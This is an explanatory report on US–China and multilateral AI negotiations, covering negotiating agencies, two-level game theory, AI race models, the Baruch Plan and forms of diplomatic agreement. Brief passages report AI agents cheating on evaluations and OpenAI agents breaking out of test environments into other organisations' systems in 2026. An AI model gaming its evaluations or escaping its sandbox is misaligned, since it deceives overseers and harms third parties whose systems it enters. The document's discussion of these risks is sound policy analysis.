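# International negotiation on AI safety and benefit-sharing among governments

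## What governments negotiate about AI, and who does the negotiating

In international negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on how to handle a technology that is built largely by companies in the United States and China but will affect people everywhere. The US and Chinese governments talk to each other directly. Other talks take place in small groups of states and at the United Nations, where all 193 member states first met to discuss AI in July 2026. Most of the results so far are political commitments, which do not bind governments under international law.

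Much of the bargaining concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Compute interests diplomats because it is physical, expensive and concentrated. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

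AI models cross borders easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse users. Most American frontier models are closed in this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese developers have sought wide adoption by releasing cheaper open models, which some American companies now use.

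Harm crosses borders by the same routes. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker abroad as well as a defender at home, and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can do damage on any machine it can reach. The benefits also cross borders, but less evenly. A hospital in a country with no AI industry can use a foreign model if it has electricity, an internet connection and the supplier's permission. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and the UN panel attributed the divide both to unequal access and to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops.

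### Three aims that talks often mix

Avoiding accidents and misunderstanding requires the least of governments. The two sides warn each other when something goes wrong, or explain how they test their models, and neither has to build less AI. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with China largely in these terms. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his speech as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It would include a direct channel for alerting the other side to serious incidents.

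Limiting dangerous development or use is harder, because each government gives something up and has to worry that the other won't. A cap on training compute, for example, would limit development. A limit on use came up in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

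Spreading benefits means giving other countries more access to AI's economic and social gains, through training, money, infrastructure or the models themselves. For many delegations, this is the purpose of the negotiation. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before its Geneva meeting in July. Most other groups ranked safety first.

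A government can want one of these aims and refuse another. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Combining the aims can also lead a government to reject a proposal. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, said this would need Chinese cooperation, and urged Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, ABC News reported. Amodei had combined a slowdown for both countries with chip restrictions on China alone, and the ministry seems to have been objecting mostly to the restrictions.

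### Who acts for each government

In the United States, the authority to negotiate comes from the president, who can delegate it to almost any department. For AI talks with China, it has gone to the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue began on Trump's instruction, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The September round was part of wider economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and that a tariff truce and rare-earth minerals were on the same agenda. This arrangement gives AI the attention of people close to both leaders, but it also makes it easy to trade a promise on AI for a concession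 on tariffs.

The Treasury also has a role at home, where it leads a voluntary scheme with two security agencies. Under the scheme, set up by an executive order in June 2026, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had a finished testing framework two months after the order but did not publish it.

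The State Department works on AI mainly with friendly countries. It coordinates Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, however, an adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for advanced chips, which are what China most wants. Commerce also houses the government's AI testing centre, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. In October, Trump announced a task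 force that sits above all these departments, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to coordinate federal AI efforts, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

China also divides the work. He Lifeng leads the economic talks. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China on AI governance and helped organise the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. At that conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, released an action plan for international AI cooperation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran that month's meeting of Asia-Pacific digital ministers. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the Chinese public, and the Ministry of Commerce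 runs export controls. None of these bodies can settle a large question without the Communist Party leadership. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties.

In the United Kingdom, the Foreign Office handles treaties, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models that companies choose to share and has no statutory power to demand them. Ministers can make political commitments on their own authority, but they must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it.

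The European Union's procedure is longer. The Commission recommends talks, the member governments in the Council authorise them and later conclude the agreement, and the European Parliament must usually consent. National security remains with the member states, so a promise about military AI would largely have to come from them. Within the EU, the Commission has more power than its British or American counterparts. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines without the developer's consent.

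### What a technical institute can contribute

Suppose two governments agree to warn each other of "serious incidents" and to test models before release. A diplomat can draft that agreement, but someone else has to work out which incidents are serious, which tests to run, what score should cause alarm, and whether the test measured the right thing.

An AI security or safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. One such institute, CAISSI, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, according to NIST, its parent institute. Its researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, an important problem for any agreement based on test results.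 They can also examine a rival's model without permission if its weights are public. They assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

An institute cannot commit its government to anything, and it is useful abroad only if foreigners believe its findings. CAISSI's mandate makes that harder. As set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese or European official could reasonably see CAISSI as an advocate as well as a laboratory.

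It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political influence on the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The lack of published research may be the larger problem for foreign governments, because it prevents them from checking the centre's results.

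### How a government arrives at a position

With so many agencies involved, "the American position" or "the Chinese position" is itself the outcome of a negotiation. The standard account is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), which describes a leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the discussion on each side about whether to accept the result Level II.

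Level II ends in ratification, which Putnam defines broadly as any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. Both a Senate vote and an agency's willingness to write the necessary rule count. The idea also applies outside democracies, and Putnam's examples include the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

The central concept is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments with win-sets $W_A$ and $W_B$ can reach a deal only if the sets overlap ($W_A \cap W_B \neq \varnothing$), because both must be able to ratify it.

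In a hypothetical case, governments A and B bargain over how many days' notice each will give before one of its companies releases a frontier model. A's domestic constituents will accept any deal of 10 days or more, and B's will accept any deal of 30 days or less, so the two governments could agree on anything from 10 to 30 days. If B's legislature then declares that it will accept at most 15, the range shrinks to 10 to 15 days, which is closer to what B wanted, so the constraint helps B. If the legislature will accept at most 5, no deal is possible. American negotiators have often used the milder form of this constraint. During the Panama Canal talks, the Secretary of State reminded the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

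Small win-sets also make promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant the promise but lacked the domestic support to keep it. The other side may find it hard to tell which has happened, and a government that cheats has an incentive to blame its legislature.

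Foreign pressure can also help a faction that is losing at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and Japan promised faster growth. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and probably could not have won without the foreign pressure. The foreign demands would also have failed without domestic support.

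Putnam offers all this as a metaphor, not yet a theory, and one weakness is that outsiders can rarely see a win-set until somebody has tested it. Roesch argues in *The Six-Party Talks* that Putnam's account of ratification is underdeveloped, and proposes treating each government as the agent of domestic principals who differ from place to place and over time. This correction seems useful for AI, where the person whose approval counts may be a committee chairman one month and the president the next.

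### A present case: the American division over chips

In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, in exchange for a 25% tariff. The 2026 dispute was over Chinese access to chips that were still banned, either through smuggling or by renting them from data centres abroad.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed it each time. Its sources were six unnamed officials and others briefed on the discussions. At the November meeting, Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly all wanted the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson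 denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

Ten days later Commerce issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The press release from BIS (2026) oddly described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reported that one former official took this to mean Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Within hours Trump, on his way to Asia to meet Xi, told reporters that there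 were "two different views" and that neither was right or wrong.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott threatened to compel Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify after Lutnick backed out of a hearing, and the White House then agreed to a new date, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026).

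The rule was not part of any agreement with China, but it shows why He Lifeng has to estimate whether Bessent can deliver what he promises. If Bessent offered to relax chip controls, Commerce would have to write the change, and Moolenaar and Scott would probably attack it. If he promised some new restraint, the Chinese side would remember that three presidential approvals in one year had produced nothing for months. Bessent could make either promise sincerely and still fail to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The same division in Washington also gives Bessent an excuse to concede nothing.

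The rule took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. A day later Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported. That day he also described the understanding on military decisions. One reading is that the American side could not have ratified a deal on advanced chips, while no faction had much reason to oppose a general statement about human involvement. Chinese negotiators also have to contend with factions at home. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the more influential voices in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia chips altogether. If so, an American offer to sell more of them would win fewer concessions than Washington might suppose.

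### Milestones, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China among them, sign a declaration on frontier AI risks.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first formal government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
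- **February 2025:** The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit.
- **July 2026:** The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree at the White House on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.
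- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

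## When rival governments gain from an agreement

A government gains from an agreement when it expects to do better with the agreement than if the talks failed. Each government judges this by its own interests and its own guesses about the future. Both sides have to expect a gain before they will sign, but the gains can be very unequal.

Governments don't have to like each other or share values to gain from an agreement. In an example from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), hostile powers can leave each other's spy satellites alone because each values its own and expects the other to retaliate. Shared values don't guarantee an agreement. Fearon uses the United States and France as his example of two countries that each refuse to back down over a trade concession. The distrust between Washington and Beijing therefore doesn't settle whether both could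 gain from an agreement on AI. That depends on what each could win by racing, what it could lose, and how likely it thinks the loss is.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong governments are competing to build a very powerful AI system. The first to build it gets a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Each can race or restrain itself, going slowly enough to do careful safety work. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe hurts both governments equally, whoever causes it.

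The probability of catastrophe is 2% if both restrain, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. A government that races alone wins 90% of the time. Otherwise the odds are even. If $C$ is the cost of a catastrophe, in the same units as the prize, each government's payoff is

$$100 \times P(\text{win}) - P(\text{catastrophe}) \times C$$

With a cost of 200, for example, a lone racer expects $90 - 0.15 \times 200 = 60$.

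| | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 46 each | 42 each |
| One races | 60 for the racer, −20 for the other | 30 for the racer, −50 for the other |
| Both race | 10 each | −30 each |

At a cost of 200, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gets 60 by racing and 46 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 10 by racing and −20 by holding back. So both race and get 10 each, although both would get 46 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would gain 36 from an agreement to hold back, but a promise alone won't secure that gain, because each would do better by breaking it.

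At a cost of 400, racing against a restrained rival brings 30, which is less than the 42 from mutual restraint, so neither government wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its promise. But each still prefers to race if it expects the other to, because racing then brings −30 and restraint −50. Both can therefore end up racing out of fear. This is an assurance game, in which each side restrains itself if it trusts the other to do the same. With these payoffs, each government needs to be at least 62.5% confident that the other will restrain itself.

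The switch happens at a cost of about 308, above which $50 - 0.02C$ is greater than $90 - 0.15C$. Above a cost of 800, each government would hold back even if the other raced, so they would hardly need an agreement.

No government knows the true numbers, so which game it thinks it is playing depends on its beliefs. An official might accept that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400 but put the three risks at 2%, 5% and 6%. The payoffs are then 70 for racing alone, 42 for mutual restraint, 26 for mutual racing and −10 for restraint while the other side races, which is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two people who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about whether to race because they estimate the risks differently.

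Fear on one side also isn't enough to prevent a race. If one government estimates the harm at 400 and its rival estimates it at 200, the rival will race whatever the first government does, and the first, seeing this, will race too. The more fearful government would gain a great deal by convincing its rival that the danger is greater, perhaps more than by getting a promise not to race. But the rival has reason to doubt warnings from a competitor that wants it to slow down.

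### What formal race models add

Many of the more elaborate models of this contest start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, $n$ teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, where $e$ measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all teams.

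When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, every team chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity ($e = 1$) and $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero, an implausibly neat result, but the direction makes sense: a team that minds losing less will take fewer risks to win.

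Surprisingly, the risk in the two-team case rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn both teams' capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This would be a problem for diplomats who hope that openness will calm a race.

Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a technology race more dangerous depends partly on how much luck affects the outcome. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which the state that is ahead does not always win. It calls a race decisive when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Knowing a rival's strength lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and take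 less care over safety. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate their model, though not to test it. The first, the missile race of the 1950s, shows the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Sputnik is the contrary case, in which a close rival's public success made the Americans hurry.

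Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's work could cause disasters too, both sides took less care, because neither got the full benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, where a losing developer's systems can also escape its control.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) concluded that a follower, the state that is behind in a race, waits to use a risky technology until it catches up if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. A capable follower in a very hostile race takes risks with safety to try to gain the advantage, and the shared risk can fall if it catches up. They also found that making a technology safer can make states more willing to use it, which partly offsets the safety gain.

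*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15% risk if it wins. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that each state will race whatever the other does if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

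The outcome can be different when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides behaved alike. The same formulas imply that the leader will pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from a catastrophe is about equal to the value of the prize. The follower will keep racing until the harm is about 3.7 times that value, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Between those two levels of harm, the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution, so it isn't irrational for someone in Washington to fear this.

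The 15% figure is the weak point, because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked researchers about bad outcomes from AI in general, rather than the added risk from a government's decision to race. They also argue that fear of losing control is growing, making a moratorium more plausible, but much of their political evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one item, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, is no longer in force. The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, are probably better evidence that perceptions could shift.

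Most of these models leave out a lot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is typical in treating the race as a contest between two equal players, which it lists as a limitation because companies and smaller states may be racing too. Governments cannot learn how large the risk is from any of these models, which are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter.

### Why a long future can delay a deal

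The example so far has included only one possible agreement, but in practice there are many, and governments disagree about which to choose. A cap on training compute could be high or low, could start now or in three years, and could be the same for every country or proportional to the compute each already has.

Fearon divides cooperation into two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers. They then have to keep the deal, although each could gain in the short run by cheating. Scholars had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, because a state that cheats today loses cooperation later. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes deals easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes the terms harder to settle, because a patient government is more willing to hold out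 for a better deal when that deal will last for decades.

If the two sides don't settle at once, the expected delay in his model is

$$T = \frac{x - y}{r\,[\,1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x - y)\,]}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are what one state would get each year under its better and its worse deal, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two states' annual losses without a deal, and $r$ is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year, one deal splits it 70–30, the other splits it 30–70, and each state loses 0.2 a year without a deal. The expected delay is four years at a discount rate of 10%, and eight years if both states are more patient and discount at 5%.

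An AI agreement would probably have this problem in a severe form. A limit adopted now would preserve an American lead for as long as it lasted, while one adopted after Chinese chipmakers had caught up would preserve something like parity. The longer both governments expect the limit to last, the more reason Washington has to insist on terms that suit it now, and the more reason Beijing has to wait. Greater fear of going without a deal shortens the delay. If each side's annual loss without a deal rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected delay halves.

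Governments that expect AI to give someone a decisive advantage within two or three years face the reverse of Fearon's problem. They have less reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms would matter for less time, but they also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

Fearon also concludes that governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect no deal to hold, for instance because they couldn't detect cheating. The US–China dialogue has so far produced no cap on anything. This could mean that the two sides are far apart on terms, or equally that neither thinks a cap is enforceable and they have barely begun to bargain over one.

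### The case for keeping a lead

Many Americans think their government should not offer any restraint. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead and urged the country to extend its lead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to get ahead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

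On this view, equal restraint favors the follower. The leader gives up a likely win, while the follower gets time to build chips and copy methods. If the follower is an authoritarian state and goes on to win, the leader's citizens may have to live with the result for a very long time. Roussel and colleagues quote a columnist at the American Enterprise Institute who warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The columnist pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

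Safety is also an argument for a lead, and the race models partly support it. A developer that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can spend six months on testing and still finish first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level rises with its margin over the second team until, at a wide enough margin, it takes every precaution. A treaty that turned a comfortable lead into a close race could therefore make a disaster more likely.

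The worked example shows when this argument is strong. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning whenever both sides behave alike, and catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, then mutual racing gives the leader a payoff of $80 - 40 = 40$. Mutual restraint gives it $100q - 4$, where $q$ is its chance of winning after restraint has given the follower time to catch up. The leader gains from restraint as long as $q$ stays above 44%, so it could lose a large part of its lead and still benefit. But an official who thinks that mutual racing carries a 6% risk of catastrophe, rather than 20%, would value the race at 68 and reject any deal that pushed $q$ below 72%. People who dispute whether America should slow down often disagree about how much of its lead it would keep or how much the risk would fall.

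Whether the United States keeps its lead over China depends largely on compute, where its advantage is much bigger than in models. The UN panel's figures for the largest supercomputers imply a ratio of about five to one. Wang puts the overall compute advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, made a narrower but more concrete comparison for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia, calculated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with chip sales to estimate the site's computing capacity. Their estimate was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is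 about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's. The 7% compares two individual sites and should not be read as a ratio between countries.

China has plenty of power to run data centres, and Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that its electricity build-out could help it narrow the gap with the US. Chips are the bigger constraint. Somala and Bye (2026) expect in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

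Parrack answers the case against restraint by proposing to run frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast, because not all experiments can usefully run in parallel. Under the proposal, the United States could use some of its few months' lead to work on safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips. It would also have about nine times as much AI as China at work in its economy and armed forces. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

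The 1.9 is a rough estimate, and Parrack takes seriously the possibility that China could pool its compute when American companies can't, or that export controls could fail. Chinese developers are also only months behind despite having far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One way to keep up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that works well enough, a compute lead may produce a smaller lead in models than Parrack hopes, though it would still allow much wider deployment.

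A lead improves safety only if the developer chooses to use the extra time for safety work. An American company six months ahead of China may be two weeks ahead of another American company, and it will worry about the closer rival. A wide national lead may also make the other side more reckless, as Stafford and colleagues would predict if China is hostile and capable enough to gamble. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, agrees that stopping autocracies from using AI to dominate the world is essential, but points out that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous wherever it was built. She wants the managers of any government-led American project to keep the option of abandoning the race.

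A large gap between the leader and the follower also changes what they can offer each other. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the follower forgoes one technology and the leader shares others. They found that when the stakes are high, the pact's success depends on the size of the gap.

### The Baruch Plan: who moves first?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build them. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control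 system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect, and controls would follow.

Both plans would have ended in a world without national atomic arsenals, which each government said it wanted. But under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Even after either plan had been carried out, the Americans would have known how to make a bomb and the Soviets would not, so a collapse of the treaty would have hurt the Soviets more.

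The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Fearon suggests that his account of bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation. The negotiations over the Baruch Plan partly fit this account, because each side held out for the terms that favoured it. But enforcement was just as much of an obstacle, and it was hard to separate from the bargaining. The order of the plan's steps mattered so much because neither government trusted the other to take the next one. Stalin may also have been unwilling to accept any plan that left the Soviet Union without a bomb, in which case no agreement was possible.

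Talks on AI could stall in the same way. The United States would be following Baruch's sequence if it offered to relax its chip controls only after China had proved its restraint, and China would be following Gromyko's if it demanded the chips first. Amodei's joint slowdown would have kept the chip controls in place and preserved the leader's advantage throughout, whereas Baruch promised that the United States would eventually give up its advantage.

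## Diplomatic instruments, from joint statements to treaties

Baruch and Gromyko both proposed treaties, the most demanding form of agreement between governments. Governments can also make promises in weaker forms, and have done so in nearly all their agreements on AI. The form determines who has to approve a promise, how soon it takes effect, and what the other side may do if somebody breaks it, but not how much governments promise. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues point out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

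### Eight forms an agreement can take

A joint statement is a text two or more governments issue together, usually after a meeting. Leaders or ministers can agree on one in days, and nobody has to ratify it. If a government breaks a commitment, the others can complain or stop cooperating, but they have no legal claim. Some understandings are weaker still, such as the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima on nuclear weapons, which appeared in each government's own account of the meeting rather than in a joint text.

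A summit declaration works the same way but has more signatories, and the host usually spends weeks or months negotiating the wording. Reluctant governments can push for weaker wording or decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in February 2025.

A UN General Assembly resolution is usually only a recommendation, which a government can ignore without breaking the law. However, Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can change expectations over time and contribute to customary law. Each member state has one vote, and drafting usually takes months. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote.

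A memorandum of understanding usually sets out how two ministries or agencies will work together. Agency heads can sign one within weeks or months. Most are non-binding, so a partner that loses interest can stop taking part. Under international law, a memorandum's legal status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal duties, not on its title, so careful drafters state their intention in the text.

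A technical standard is a shared specification, for example of how to test a model. Experts sent by national standards bodies write most international standards through organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, and a new standard typically takes about three years. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, in which case a company that ignores the standard may lose contracts or access to a market.

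"Executive agreement" is the American term for an agreement that binds the United States internationally but does not go through the Senate as a treaty. The president can conclude one alone if the Constitution or an existing law gives enough authority, or can ask both houses of Congress to approve it by simple majorities. Concluding one can take weeks or years. Other countries have the same legal remedies for a breach as under a treaty.

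A treaty is a written agreement that binds governments under international law. A head of state, a foreign minister or an authorised delegate can sign it, but most treaties take effect for a country only when it ratifies them. A party that breaks a treaty and causes harm owes reparation, and the injured party may respond in proportion, for instance by withdrawing an equivalent concession. Making a treaty usually takes years, but it can be fast. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after almost five years of talks about a wider ban. It entered into force that October.

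A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later treaties, called protocols, which governments must ratify separately. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding but mostly general, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with precise cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties can vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals the protocol already covers, without a new round of ratifications. An AI agreement would probably need a similar procedure, because a compute threshold could be out of date before the last government had ratified it.

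### Three scales for comparing them

Abbott and colleagues compare agreements on three scales. Obligation is how legally binding a rule is. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies what each party must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to others, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

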